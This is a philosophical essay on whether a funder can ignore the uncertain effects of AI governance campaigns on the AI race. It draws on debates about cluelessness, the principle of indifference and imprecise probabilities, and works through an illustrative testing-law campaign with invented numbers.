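# Do the race effects of AI governance work cancel out? Symmetry arguments for ignoring them

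## Race effects and the argument for leaving them out

AI governance is work on the rules and institutions under which companies and states build artificial intelligence. Some of it aims at domestic law, such as a requirement that developers test a powerful model before releasing it. Some of it is international, such as restricting the sale of advanced chips to a rival (an export control) or negotiating limits that several states could accept. Much of it is advocacy, in which people try to persuade officials and legislators. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group that Jason Green-Lowe led, published a model bill in April 2025, the Responsible AI Act, with testing requirements for the most advanced systems.

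People who fund or do AI governance work worry about how it affects the AI race, as well as whether bills pass. *AI race*, an entry in the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), defines an AI race as a competition between rival teams to be the first to develop advanced AI. The usual assumption is that the winner takes all or most of the benefits. A prize that large tempts teams to skimp on safety to improve their chance of winning. If the teams are states, the race may also make war between great powers more likely.

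Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model of how racing reduces safety. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest value of c minus s wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's s. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8, its rival has 0.6, and both know it. If both take every precaution, the stronger team wins and there is no risk. But the rival can get ahead by dropping its safety level to 0.7, and the stronger team then has to go below 0.9 to retake the lead. The chance of disaster is now above 10 percent, and the rival can cut its safety level again. How far the two will go depends partly on their enmity, the model's term for how much a team minds losing to another team.

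A governance project's *race effect* is the change it causes in how fast, how secretively or how carelessly rival companies or states develop AI. Its *direct benefit* is the good it does in the way it was meant to, leaving out its race effects. The direction of a race effect is often hard to tell. An export control may hold a rival back so far that the leader has time to be careful. It may also convince the rival that it is under attack, leading it to build its own chips and hide what it does with them.

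### A campaign that could push either way

Suppose a campaign briefs officials on AI as a national-security matter to win a law on mandatory testing. If the law passes, developers find some dangerous flaws before release instead of after. Suppose this direct benefit is +10 points, where +1 point means a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of an AI catastrophe. The campaign would then lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points.

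Officials who come to see AI as a national-security matter may decide that their country must have it first. They may secretly fund more AI development and lose patience with delays, including testing. The rival's officials may notice and do the same. *AI race* lists a similar hazard, that talk of a winner-take-all contest from public leaders and intellectuals is likely to hinder cooperation. But the briefings could also work as the campaigners hope. Officials might see that an accident with anyone's system would hurt them too, and open talks. The testing law might hold every domestic company to the same minimum standard, so that none of them loses ground to the others by being careful.

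Suppose the race effect could be anywhere from minus 30 to plus 30 points. The campaign as a whole could then do anything from raising the risk by 20 points to lowering it by 40. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of any real campaign.

The *expected value* of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the race effect were a coin toss between minus 30 and plus 30 points, its expected value would be zero (half of minus 30 plus half of 30), even though neither outcome is zero. *Cluelessness* means having no idea which of two acts has the better consequences. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that we are nearly always clueless about which act will in fact turn out better, because every act has countless effects that we cannot foresee. It does not follow that we are clueless about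 which act has the higher expected value, which is the comparison a funder needs.

### The argument in four premises

A funder who cannot tell which way the campaign pushes the race might reason as follows:

1. We have no more reason to expect that the project intensifies the race than that it eases it.
2. So the expected race effect is zero.
3. We can drop effects whose expected value is zero.
4. We can assess the direct benefit apart from the race.

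The conclusion is that the funder should judge the campaign by its 10 points and compare it on that basis with other uses of the money. This is the *cancellation argument*.

The step from premise 1 to premise 2 carries most of the weight. Premise 1 describes the state of our evidence and premise 2 puts a number on an effect, and to get from evidence to number one needs something like the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities which the evidence does not distinguish get equal probability. Premise 3 is close to arithmetic, at least for someone who goes by expected value alone. (A more cautious funder might mind that the 10 points come with a chance of making things 20 points worse.)

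Premise 4 is easy to overlook, and it is somewhat doubtful in the example because the same briefings produce both the direct benefit and the race effect. Officials who come to fear a rival may pass the testing law and then waive it whenever a test would delay them. Still, people often assess direct benefits in isolation. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a 2025 essay from the series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe values a human life at $1 million, so a 0.1 percent chance of avoiding a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion. Green-Lowe weighs this against compliance costs of about $1 billion a year for the whole industry. The calculation leaves out the race with China, which Green-Lowe addresses elsewhere in the series as a separate objection.

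### Why the argument appeals

A funder who insists on settling the sign of every race effect before acting may never fund anything. Refusing to fund the campaign doesn't avoid the problem, because there would be a race without it too. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote some years ago that nearly every AI-related project he investigated looked about as likely to do harm as good. That left him with almost nothing to fund except "meta" work, such as building up knowledge and talent. By 2023, Green-Lowe reports, Muehlhauser tentatively favoured some policies. If some of the projects he passed over before then were good, he missed chances to fund useful work.

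People also ignore remote effects in ordinary decisions, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. A doctor does not ask whether the patient's great-grandchild will start a war. Greaves argues that this is reasonable even though the remote effects may be enormous. When we have no reason to link an unforeseeable effect with one act rather than its alternative, that effect contributes "precisely zero" to the difference in expected value. She rejects the idea that all these later effects will in fact cancel out. She also rejects an older explanation, that the effects of an act thin out over time until they hardly matter, which G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 and J. J. C. Smart later illustrated with ripples on a pond. She thinks it is false because even a trivial act changes who meets whom and, before long, which children are born.

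That supports the cancellation argument if race effects are like the great-grandchild's war. They don't seem much like it, because a sceptical official could explain, in a few sentences each, how the briefings would intensify the race and how they would ease it.

### Nearest published statements

The remark closest in form to this argument comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) defends the view that we have no impartial reason to prefer any act over any other. He answers the objection that consequences we are unaware of cancel out in expectation, which he credits to MacAskill and to Nate Soares, a writer on AI risk. He quotes MacAskill as saying that the chance of doing harm cancels out against the chance of doing more good than one expected, so one goes "back to looking at the things you actually can estimate." This comes very close to stating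 the first three premises in order. But neither MacAskill nor Soares mentions races. MacAskill is talking about butterfly effects on who gets born over the coming thousands of years. Soares is talking about black swans, events that nobody sees coming. He says that if we have no reason to think they make an outcome more or less likely, we should leave our probability where it is and only expect it to move around more.

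A forum answer is closer to this subject. MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* (s-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), asked how people weigh the possibility that safety work backfires. Steven Byrnes, who posts as steve2152, works on AI safety and declared that conflict of interest, answered on 7 October 2021. Byrnes compared the doubter to a firefighter who won't spray a burning wall because no one knows what might happen if the wall gets wet. He thought that if a project directly reduces an important known risk, and all one can say about its second-order effects is "it's a complicated world, anything could happen", then one should do the project.

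This favours acting when side effects are merely unknown, and a funder could easily mistake it for the cancellation argument. But Byrnes adds two qualifications that make it a poor fit for race effects. He would drop a project if it had a downside as clear, specific and strong as its upside, and he thinks people have a duty to look hard for such downsides. He was also defending technical research, and wrote that he would not be at all surprised if governance projects much more often turned out good on some plausible beliefs and bad on others. He never claims that the unknown effects have an expected value of zero.

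Green-Lowe makes a similar-sounding argument in the comments under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, saying that advocacy that courts both American parties is harmless, so fear of backfire cannot justify doing no advocacy at all. Green-Lowe, too, has a stake in the question, having run an advocacy group. More importantly, the feared backfire there is partisan: one party might reject AI safety because it comes to see it as the other party's cause.

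When the essay does turn to the race, Green-Lowe assesses the effect and argues that moderate regulation would not lose the United States an arms race with China, and might widen the American lead by preventing needless transfers of technology. Green-Lowe dismisses companies' threats to move abroad as bluff, and says that anyone who still doubts that safety rules are good must at least suggest a specific harm that might outweigh the benefits. One reader replied that investment will drift towards countries with lighter rules, and that although this need not be a big concern in the near term, "it feeds back into the race dynamic." Green-Lowe answered that a little American influence is worth giving up for a lower risk of catastrophe. Here Green-Lowe is weighing one effect against the other, which would make no sense for someone who had already set the race effect to zero.

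The essay also addresses an old worry that advocates should not draw the government's attention to AI at all. Green-Lowe considers this worry out of date, now that Oprah and the Pope talk about AI. That may be right, but an official can know all about AI without yet thinking of it as a contest with a rival state, and the briefing campaign in the example gives officials that idea.

The four-premise version is therefore a reconstruction that combines MacAskill's reasoning about butterfly effects with the practical attitude of Byrnes and Green-Lowe. None of the three has offered it as an argument about race effects. It is still worth examining carefully, because a funder would need it to claim that the campaign is worth 10 points in expectation, including its race effects.

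### Cancelling out and giving no reason either way

Someone who says "I can't tell which way this pushes the race, so I leave it out" may mean that the effects cancel, so the expected race effect is zero. Or they may mean that the effects give no reason either way, which is compatible with having no idea what the expected race effect is. MichaelStJules insisted on this distinction in his exchange with Byrnes. His default attitude to publishing some kinds of safety research was deep uncertainty, and he denied that this amounts to an expected value of zero.

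Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, define the difference precisely. They represent an unsure person's beliefs with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Two options are equally good if they have the same expected value on every assignment in the set. If one assignment favours the first option and another favours the second, it is indeterminate which is better.

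If the campaign's race effects cancel, every assignment the funder finds reasonable puts the expected race effect at zero and the total at 10 points. Suppose instead that one reasonable assignment puts the expected race effect at minus 15 and another puts it at plus 15. The total is then minus 5 on the first and plus 25 on the second, so the funder cannot say whether the campaign is better than nothing.

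People who hold only the weaker claim can still disregard the race. One proposal for doing so is bracketing, which gives no weight to consequences one cannot compare. But this may be a weaker reason for choosing an act than if those consequences were equally good in expectation. A commenter on Clifton's forum post *Bracketing Cluelessness* found it somewhat compelling to choose the act that does more good where one can compare, while being clueless about the rest, but felt a much stronger duty when the rest was equally good in expectation.

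## When unknown effects do cancel

It seems fine for a doctor to ignore what a patient's great-grandchild might do, but it is hard to say why. The philosopher James Lenman thought consequentialists had no good answer. They hold that an act is right or wrong entirely because of how good its consequences are, and Lenman objected in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we know next to nothing about most of those consequences.

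*The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell, 2023) reconstructs the argument against consequentialism from three premises. They are that we have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be, that according to consequentialism those effects determine what we ought to do, and that an adequate moral theory has to be able to guide us. The argument concludes that consequentialism is inadequate because it can't guide us. In the standard illustration, a doctor many centuries ago saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

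A lecture handout on MIT OpenCourseWare argues that if only total consequences count, it is very nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly, because starting the Holocaust changed who was born afterwards on an enormous scale. Obviously we can tell, so the handout concludes that something must be wrong with consequentialism.

The natural reply is that people should go by expected value, not by how things will in fact turn out. Lenman objected that even if the distant effects averaged out at zero, a known benefit would be "a drop in the ocean" beside them, and so a very weak reason to act. Chappell seems right to answer that what matters is the size of the drop. The campaign's direct benefit is 10 points whether its race effects could reach 30 points or 3,000. Lenman's other main complaint is harder to dismiss. He said that getting an average of zero requires assuming that unknown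 possibilities are equally likely, and he thought we have no right to assume that.

### Greaves's reply for simple cases

Greaves concedes a good deal to Lenman, since she too denies that the actual effects of an act cancel out. Adding more independent effects makes their likely total bigger. If someone repeatedly tosses a coin, stepping left for heads and right for tails, many of the steps undo one another, but the walker is on average about 8 steps from the start after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000.

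Greaves claims that the *expected* effects cancel. Suppose you can help an old lady across a road. Helping her might delay a stranger by a few seconds, so that the stranger conceives a different child, whose descendant becomes a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But for any story of this sort, Greaves writes, there is a counterpart "precisely as plausible as the original" in which *not* helping leads to the dictator.

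Let q be the probability that helping would produce the dictator and walking past would not, and let r be the probability of the reverse. If the dictator does an amount of harm D, this possibility adds rD − qD to the expected value of helping over walking past. When q and r are equal, that is zero, whatever their value and however large D is. If the same is true of every other accident of this kind, together they add nothing, and we can decide based on the effects we can foresee.

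Greaves justifies setting q equal to r by the principle of indifference, which she takes to constrain the probabilities a person may rationally hold. She concedes to Lenman that her reply needs some principle of this kind. Without one, we could not criticise a person who is 90 percent sure that helping leads to the dictator but agrees that there is no reason to think so.

### A test: exchange the project and its absence

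These counterpart stories suggest a test that a funder could use. The funder would write down what they know that bears on some effect of the project, then swap "do the project" and "do not do the project" throughout. If the new version is as believable as the original, the effect is a case of simple cluelessness and its expected value is zero. If the new version is false or makes no sense, its expected value may still be zero, but this argument doesn't show it.

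Suppose the campaign's first briefing, on a Tuesday morning, makes one official leave the building ten minutes late. The official shares a lift with a defence contractor and comes away convinced that the country needs a secret AI programme, which lowers the value of the outcome by 30 points. Now exchange the two cases, so that the official meets the contractor only if there is no briefing and the official leaves at the usual time. We know nothing about the contractor's movements, so we have no reason to think either story more likely. If each has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the first takes 0.0003 points off the expected value of the campaign and the second adds 0.0003. The two effects cancel, so accidents of timing like this one pass the test.

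The effects of what the campaigners tell officials do not cancel in this way. The funder might write, "If the campaign tells officials that AI is a strategic weapon, some of them will want their country to have it first." Negating the condition gives, "If the campaign does *not* tell officials that AI is a strategic weapon, some of them will want their country to have it first." Some officials may want that anyway, but they would not have got the idea from the campaign.

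The funder may object that the briefing could also lead officials to open talks with the rival. It could, but both stories describe what happens if the campaign goes ahead, so the second is not the first with the project and its absence swapped. The second depends on different people's motives, and we would judge it by different evidence, including whatever we can learn about how officials respond to national-security messages. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the two were exactly equal in likelihood and size.

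Greaves makes the same contrast with other examples. Moving your hand to the left might set off a hurricane in Bangladesh, and so might keeping it still, and these two possibilities are plainly symmetrical. The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few support opposite conclusions, but they aren't symmetrical. She adds that no sensible principle requires equal confidence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

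### How the answer depends on the list

A funder might still apply the principle of indifference and assign a probability of one half each to "the race intensifies" and "the race eases". The oldest objection to this principle is that the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

Suppose for simplicity that the race effect is always either minus 30 or plus 30 points and that the campaign works in only one way. If a funder gives these two possibilities equal probability, the expected race effect is zero. But a funder who has thought about how the race might intensify could list three possibilities: officials secretly fund more AI development, officials lose patience with testing, or the race eases. If each has a probability of one third, there is a two-thirds chance of minus 30, and the expected race effect is minus 10. Another funder, who has thought more about the benefits,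 might list an intensified race, talks with the rival, and a common minimum standard for domestic companies. The expected race effect is then plus 10.

| Possibilities with equal probability | Expected race effect | Campaign as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Race intensifies; race eases | 0 | +10 |
| Secret funding; impatience with testing; race eases | −10 | 0 |
| Race intensifies; talks with the rival; common standard | +10 | +20 |

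These funders all have the same evidence, but they have written different lists. The campaign is worth nothing on one list and 20 points on another.

Greaves replies that such puzzles refute only the unrestricted principle. In her example, you know only that a book from a shelf has a cover of a single colour. The chance that it's red could be one half (red or not red) or one in however many colours there are. Neither division is especially natural, so the principle shouldn't apply here. But it would be rash to give up all reasoning of this kind. If you know only that a coin has two sides, any probability of heads other than one half looks arbitrary. Medical statisticians often start from a "flat" distribution that treats the possibilities alike, so someone who rejected all indifference reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about a test result.

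She concedes that we don't yet know how to state the right restriction for most cases of interest. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, similarly argues that we cannot defend the principle independently but cannot do without it in practical reasoning either. The principle therefore rests largely on our judgement about particular cases, which is not very satisfying.

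Still, the case for cancellation is much stronger in the lift story than in the table. However finely you divide the ways the briefing could lead to the meeting in the lift, you can divide the ways its absence could do so just as finely. Each way on one side has a partner on the other, so the sum stays at zero. Secret funding and international talks do not pair off like this, so the total depends on how many of each the funder happened to think of.

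### When symmetries compete

There need not be one natural way to divide up the possibilities, as Norton (2008) shows with an old puzzle in *Ignorance and Indifference*. A glass contains wine and water, and all we know is that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is then also between 1/2 and 2. If we spread the probability evenly over the first ratio, the chance that there is more water than wine is two thirds, because the stretch from 1 to 2 is twice as long as the stretch from 1/2 to 1. If we spread it evenly over the second ratio, the chance that there is more *wine* than water is two thirds. The two descriptions are identical except that "wine" and "water" have changed places, so neither is more natural than the other.

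Some uneven distributions solve this puzzle by treating wine and water alike, and all of them put the chance of more water at one half. But Norton shows that if we are ignorant enough, we face several symmetries at once and can't respect them all. Suppose we know only that some quantity x lies between 0 and 1. We could equally describe it by 1 − x, which also lies between 0 and 1. If our beliefs must be the same under both descriptions, half the probability must lie below 0.5. But we could also replace x with 1 − √(2x − x²). This has the same range, and applying it twice gives back x, so the two descriptions are again symmetrical. Now half the probability must lie below about 0.29. Both can be true only if there is no probability between 0.29 and 0.5. Norton's proof extends this to all the remaining intervals between 0 and 1, so the probabilities can't add up to 1.

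He accepts indifference but thinks it is a mistake to treat complete ignorance as a probability distribution. In his account, someone who is completely ignorant has the same degree of belief in every claim that could be either true or false. That includes a claim and its negation, as well as "the race eases" and the broader claim "the race eases or stays as it is". No probability distribution can assign degrees of belief this way. You can't use them to calculate an average, so a completely ignorant funder would have no expected race effect, and an estimate of zero would be as unfounded as an estimate of minus 10.

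The best defence of Greaves is that we aren't completely ignorant about accidents. Norton accepts equal probabilities where we know enough to pick out the right way to divide up the possibilities. With dice, he notes, physical symmetry is the more reliable guide, since every fact that favours one face is matched by a fact that favours each of the others. A similar symmetry seems to hold for delayed officials and passing contractors.

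Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, is sceptical of Greaves's appeal to indifference even in the simple cases, but he reaches much the same conclusion from objective chances. How a coin lands may depend on exactly how you toss it, but the chance of heads is one half for any ordinary toss. Arriving at the pub a millisecond later may change who is born for the rest of history, but it makes no difference, or almost none, to the *chance* that a future Hitler is among them. So the lift meeting is about as likely with the briefing as without it because of how such accidents happen, and we need no special rule for ignorance. This gives us "about zero" rather than "exactly zero", which should be good enough for a funder.

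Hájek also describes a Galton board, an upright board studded with pegs that balls bounce down through. Nobody can predict where a single ball will land, but releasing the balls further to the left moves the whole pile at the bottom to the left. Changing the time of a briefing is like disturbing one ball's bounce, whereas telling officials that AI is a strategic weapon is more like moving the release point, except that the funder doesn't know which way the point has moved.

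### Are there any simple cases?

Some critics think there are no simple cases. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. The old lady might tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger, and they may grow up to be more charitable and more drawn to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Greaves's main example of *complex* cluelessness, where there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, comes from that sort of giving, so on this argument helping someone across a road is a complex case too.

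Forum critics have made much the same argument. One argued that seeing an act of kindness might make onlookers kinder, and that no opposite effect is equally plausible, since hardly anyone would take the act as a sign that bullying is normal. A reader suggested a cleaner example, the choice between helping the old lady on a Monday and on a Tuesday. The critic replied that people apparently use social media more on Tuesdays, so a good deed done then is slightly more likely to be shared. The critic thought one could find an asymmetry like this in any example, and that uncertainty comes in degrees rather than in two sharply separate kinds.

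This is a good objection to sorting whole acts into simple and complex, but it is much weaker if we sort *effects* instead. Helping the old lady has some effects through the stories she tells, which fail the exchange test, and others through whom she happens to delay, which pass it. An act can have both kinds of effect, and so can the choice of a date for the briefing. If the campaigners know that their Tuesday falls the day after the rival announces a big military AI programme, they know something about how the officials will hear the message. They should consider that effect separately from the accidental ones.

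The critic also said that these far-fetched stories are so unlikely that they can be ignored in practice. That seems right for the stories about grandchildren and social media. It doesn't apply to the briefing, because the campaign is paying to change how officials think about AI. If Yim is right, the cancellation argument is weaker still, because even the road-crossing case no longer shows that unknown effects cancel.

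### Symmetrical beliefs and believing in a symmetry

But suppose the funder's evidence about the race were balanced, so that every reason to expect a worse race was matched by an equally good reason to expect a calmer one. Premise 1 of the cancellation argument would then be true. Would the expected race effect be zero?

We might judge that an act has no expected value because we know it makes no difference, or because we are clueless about whether it is incredibly good or incredibly bad. Lenman objected that it makes no sense to treat these cases alike. Chappell answers that the difference is real but should affect only our attitudes. In the second case we should feel far more anxious and wish much harder for information, but we should not assess the act any differently. There is reason to think the difference matters for more than our attitudes.

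De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry*, use two coins to explain the difference between being indifferent and being undecided. You know that the first coin, and the way someone will toss it, are perfectly symmetrical. You know nothing about the second coin, which might be fair, heavily loaded or two-headed. Someone offers you a choice between a bet that wins a euro on heads and loses one on tails, and the reverse bet. With the first coin you are *indifferent*, so you would swap either bet for the other if someone added a cent. With the second coin you have no reason to prefer either bet, but that leaves you *undecided*, and an extra cent need not settle the choice.

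In both cases, what you believe stays the same if we relabel heads as tails. In the first case alone, you also believe that the *coin* is symmetrical. De Cooman and Miranda argue that a single exact probability can't express this difference, because one half is the only probability that relabelling leaves unchanged, whichever coin you have. They use a set of probability assignments instead. Your belief is weakly symmetrical if relabelling turns every assignment in the set into one that is also in the set, and strongly symmetrical if relabelling leaves each assignment unchanged. For the unknown coin, a set that contains both "90 percent heads" and "10 percent heads" can be weakly symmetrical, because relabelling turns each into the other, but it isn't strongly symmetrical.

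The same test can be applied to the race effect by flipping its sign instead of the coin's labels. Suppose that the funder's reasonable assignments put the expected race effect anywhere from minus 30 to plus 30 points. Flipping the sign swaps each value with its opposite, so the range as a whole stays the same. An expected effect of exactly zero also stays the same, as does a range from minus 5 to plus 5. Balanced evidence is compatible with all of these, so it does not show that the expected effect is zero. On the widest range, the funder is not justified in valuing the campaign at 10 points.

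If the funder knows only that the race effect lies between minus 30 and plus 30, the case for the widest range is even stronger. De Cooman and Miranda prove that the only belief unchanged (in the weak sense) under *every* way of transforming the possibilities is the one that rules out no probability assignment. The funder also can't treat symmetry under all of those transformations as a known fact about the world. De Cooman and Miranda prove that anyone who tried would accept bets that are certain to lose money, a result related to Norton's problem with competing symmetries.

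None of this undermines the road-crossing case. Greaves claims that *any* probabilities a person may rationally hold make the two mirror-image stories equally likely. That is symmetry in the strong sense, and it does make the expected value zero. We can claim this symmetry because we know that accidents of timing are about as likely to go one way as the other, which is more like knowing that a coin is fair than knowing nothing about it.

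A funder can resist by insisting that a rational person always has one exact probability for everything. De Cooman and Miranda agree that the distinction then disappears. Even if we use a set of probability assignments, but only as a list of candidates for the one true assignment, balanced evidence requires every candidate to be symmetrical, so the expected race effect is zero. But the funder still needs the evidence to be balanced. For that, changing the sign of the effect would have to turn the reasons to think that frightened officials will rush to build AI into the reasons to think that they will negotiate, and it doesn't.

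## When there are reasons on both sides

If the reasons to expect a worse race don't mirror the reasons to expect a calmer one, the funder has to weigh them, and there may be no clear way to do that. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Her definition requires the reasons on each side to suggest that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would *tend* to be substantially better than those of the other.

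Greaves's main example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it prevents the deaths of young children, an effect they can estimate from fairly solid data. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years and may have children. Falling child mortality also affects how many children other people have. These population effects may well be far larger than the benefit to the child, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide less and citizens may stop demanding more.

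The campaign's 10 points are the same sort of figure, an estimate of only the effects that someone knows how to estimate. The race effects it leaves out fit Greaves's description well. The case for a worse race depends on how closely the rival is watching, while the case for a calmer one depends on what the tests cost and whether anyone enforces them. We could learn that every domestic company will obey the testing law and still have no idea how the rival's generals will interpret the briefings.

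Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, describes the very similar case of persuading the US government to take the risk of nuclear catastrophe more seriously. Rivals might see a bigger American effort against nuclear proliferation as part of a plan to disarm or pressure them. American officials might become more worried about Russia and more ready to retaliate. The campaign's critics could make both points about AI almost word for word.

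### Beliefs too vague for one number

A funder in this position may be unable to give a single number for the expected race effect. A *credal set* represents such a vague belief as a set of probability assignments. When the evidence doesn't favour one assignment over certain others, the funder keeps them all, which gives a range of expected values. DiGiovanni stresses that there is a range because the evidence and the principles of good reasoning don't determine one number, not because the funder is uncertain about a true value that more thought would reveal.

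Under the usual rule for choosing with a credal set, you may choose an option unless another has a higher expected value on *every* probability assignment in the set. Here is how the campaign compares with doing nothing, which is worth zero.

| Expected race effect | Campaign as a whole | Campaign with 5 more points of direct benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | +10 | +15 |
| −5 to +5 | +5 to +15 | +10 to +20 |
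| −30 to +30 | −20 to +40 | −15 to +45 |

If the race effect is exactly zero in expectation, the campaign beats doing nothing by 10 points. It is also better if the range is narrow, so a funder doesn't need an exact number to have good reason to act. On the widest range, some reasonable assignments make the campaign 20 points worse than doing nothing and others make it 40 points better, so neither funding it nor refraining is better, and the rule permits both.

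A fair coin toss between minus 30 and plus 30 belongs in the top row, because the funder knows the odds. The bottom row covers cases where the funder can't say what the odds are.

### Five more points

Suppose the campaigners make the testing law stronger, which raises the direct benefit from 10 points to 15. On the widest range, the campaign as a whole is then worth between minus 15 and plus 45. That range still includes zero, so the extra benefit doesn't settle whether to fund the campaign.

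This shows that funding and refraining were not equally good. The 5 points need not settle the choice, just as an extra cent on a bet about the unknown coin need not. Greaves contrasts such cases with the story of Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two equally good options. Most of us would just pick one, and if someone improved either slightly, we would take the better one.

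The same test works when the funder compares the campaign with another project. A training scheme for people who test AI systems, for example, might be worth exactly 10 points and have no race effects. If the campaign's expected race effect is zero, the two are tied, and the stronger law puts the campaign ahead by 5. If the expected race effect could be anything from minus 30 to plus 30, the campaign's advantage over the scheme has the same range, and the stronger law only shifts it to between minus 25 and plus 35. A funder who would still be undecided after the improvement does not really believe that the race effects cancel.

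Funding the campaign beats doing nothing on every assignment only if its direct benefit exceeds 30 points. But the two versions of the campaign are easy to compare. If the stronger law leaves the race effects unchanged, the version with that law is 5 points better on every assignment, so the funder has no good reason to choose the weaker one.

Greaves considers two alternatives to the lenient rule. A strict rule permits an act only if no alternative does better on *any* assignment, so funding the campaign and not funding it would both be wrong. Under the other rule, it is indeterminate whether an act is permitted when different acts are best on different assignments. She finds this rule the most promising explanation of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, because under either of the others the funder could just pick at random. The three rules differ on what the funder may do, but none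 of them makes the campaign worth 10 points.

### Effects that nobody has thought of

So far the funder has been trying to weigh the reasons they already know about, but there are probably others. *Unawareness* means knowing that there are relevant possibilities one has not thought of. DiGiovanni bases a much more general argument on it in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), the third in a series of forum posts.

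He is also concerned with possibilities that we can picture only in outline. "The rival races harder" could mean that the rival raises its research budget by a tenth, or that it moves its best laboratory to a secret military site and stops testing. Suppose the mild response does 5 points of harm and the severe one does 50. A harder race then does 14 points of harm on average if the funder gives the mild response 80 percent of the weight, and 41 if the severe response gets 80 percent. We can't get the weights from the outline, and dividing it into finer categories helps only until we can't picture any more detail.

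DiGiovanni argues that we shouldn't treat effects we haven't thought of as zero just because they could go either way, since the supposed balance fails once we discover one of them. His example is advocacy for the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences). Someone points out that if such advocacy makes people sympathetic to AI systems, a dangerous AI may find it easier to take over. That counts against the advocacy. It may also be a reason to think worse of the possibilities that remain undiscovered, since careful people had missed this one, but it is unclear how much worse.

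People who like to act may notice more of the considerations that favour their projects, and cautious people may notice more of the dangers. What we notice also depends a lot on whom we happen to talk to and what we happen to read. We therefore have a biased sample of the possibilities and don't know which way it is biased overall. DiGiovanni thinks it would be arbitrary to assume that the biases cancel, because we have no more reason to put the net bias at zero than at many other values.

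A commenter on DiGiovanni's 2026 summary replied that this is good news, because if discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we should correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni answered that our information suggests corrections in several directions and that their net effect is ambiguous, which isn't the same as having no correction to make.

A discovery that upsets the balance does not by itself show that zero was the wrong estimate beforehand. Suppose the funder expects to learn of one more race effect, worth either plus or minus 60 points. If the two are equally likely, the effect's expected value today is zero, even though the funder knows that the estimate will move by 60 points. DiGiovanni therefore also has to claim that we can't give exact odds, and this is where the argument needs most support. If the probability of a bad discovery could reasonably be anything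 from 30 to 70 percent, the effect's expected value could be anything from plus 24 to minus 24. Leaving out all other race effects, the campaign is then worth between minus 14 and plus 34.

The size of the undiscovered effect also matters. If it were worth only 6 points, the same vague odds would put its expected value between minus 2.4 and plus 2.4. Premise 2 would still be false, but the funder would lose very little by believing it.

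DiGiovanni thinks the range is wide enough to matter, and he works through an example from AI safety. AI control is research on using AI systems safely even if they have bad aims. He lets its effect on the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity run from a reduction of 2 percentage points to an increase of 1 (in this report's units, 200 points better to 100 points worse). The research might speed up the development of more capable AI, make companies complacent, or draw people away from more useful work. Safety work might also raise other risks, such as a war between great powers with new weapons.

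He says he made these figures up to show that we have no grounds for more precise ones. That is fair, but wide ranges need support too. A funder who writes "minus 5 to plus 5" for the campaign has no less evidence than one who writes "minus 30 to plus 30", and the campaign looks good on the narrower range.

Another reason for caution is that DiGiovanni is asking about an act's total consequences across the universe, including what happens after people or machines settle other planets, while our funder is asking only about the chance of an AI catastrophe. DiGiovanni accepts that we can trust our judgement on smaller scales, where we understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. Race effects fall somewhere between these two cases, because we understand a fair amount about how officials and companies behave, but nobody has a record of successfully steering a race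 to build advanced AI. His argument makes it hard to defend an estimate of exactly zero, but we can't use it to work out how far from zero the race effect might be.

### Acting on a best guess

A funder can also reject credal sets and insist on exact probabilities. Greaves describes this as the orthodox Bayesian view, on which a rational person settles on a number by whatever means are available. Once the funder has done so, the campaign either has a higher expected value than the alternative or it doesn't. The decision may be uncomfortable, but there is nothing special about it. Greaves says this view may be correct.

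Using exact probabilities is appealing partly because the funder has to do something. Soares, quoted by DiGiovanni, argues that when someone holds a gun to your head, you put a number on your beliefs as well as you can. Shulman thinks that vaguer probabilities lead to worse decisions and predictions. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't show that the consequences favour either choice. He adds that Shulman's argument, once spelled out, already relies on exact probabilities to determine which decisions are better.

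A more formal argument is that someone who finds options incomparable can be led into a plainly bad trade. Suppose a funder plans to support the campaign with the stronger law. By the lenient rule, doing nothing is no worse, so the funder may switch to that. The original campaign is no worse than doing nothing, so the funder may switch again. The funder now has the original campaign, which is 5 points worse than the stronger version on every assignment. DiGiovanni says the argument relies on the assumption that each choice must be judged without regard to earlier ones, which he finds much less plausible than his own premises. A funder who remembers giving up the stronger law can refuse the second switch, though it is a little odd that the right choice should depend on an earlier one.

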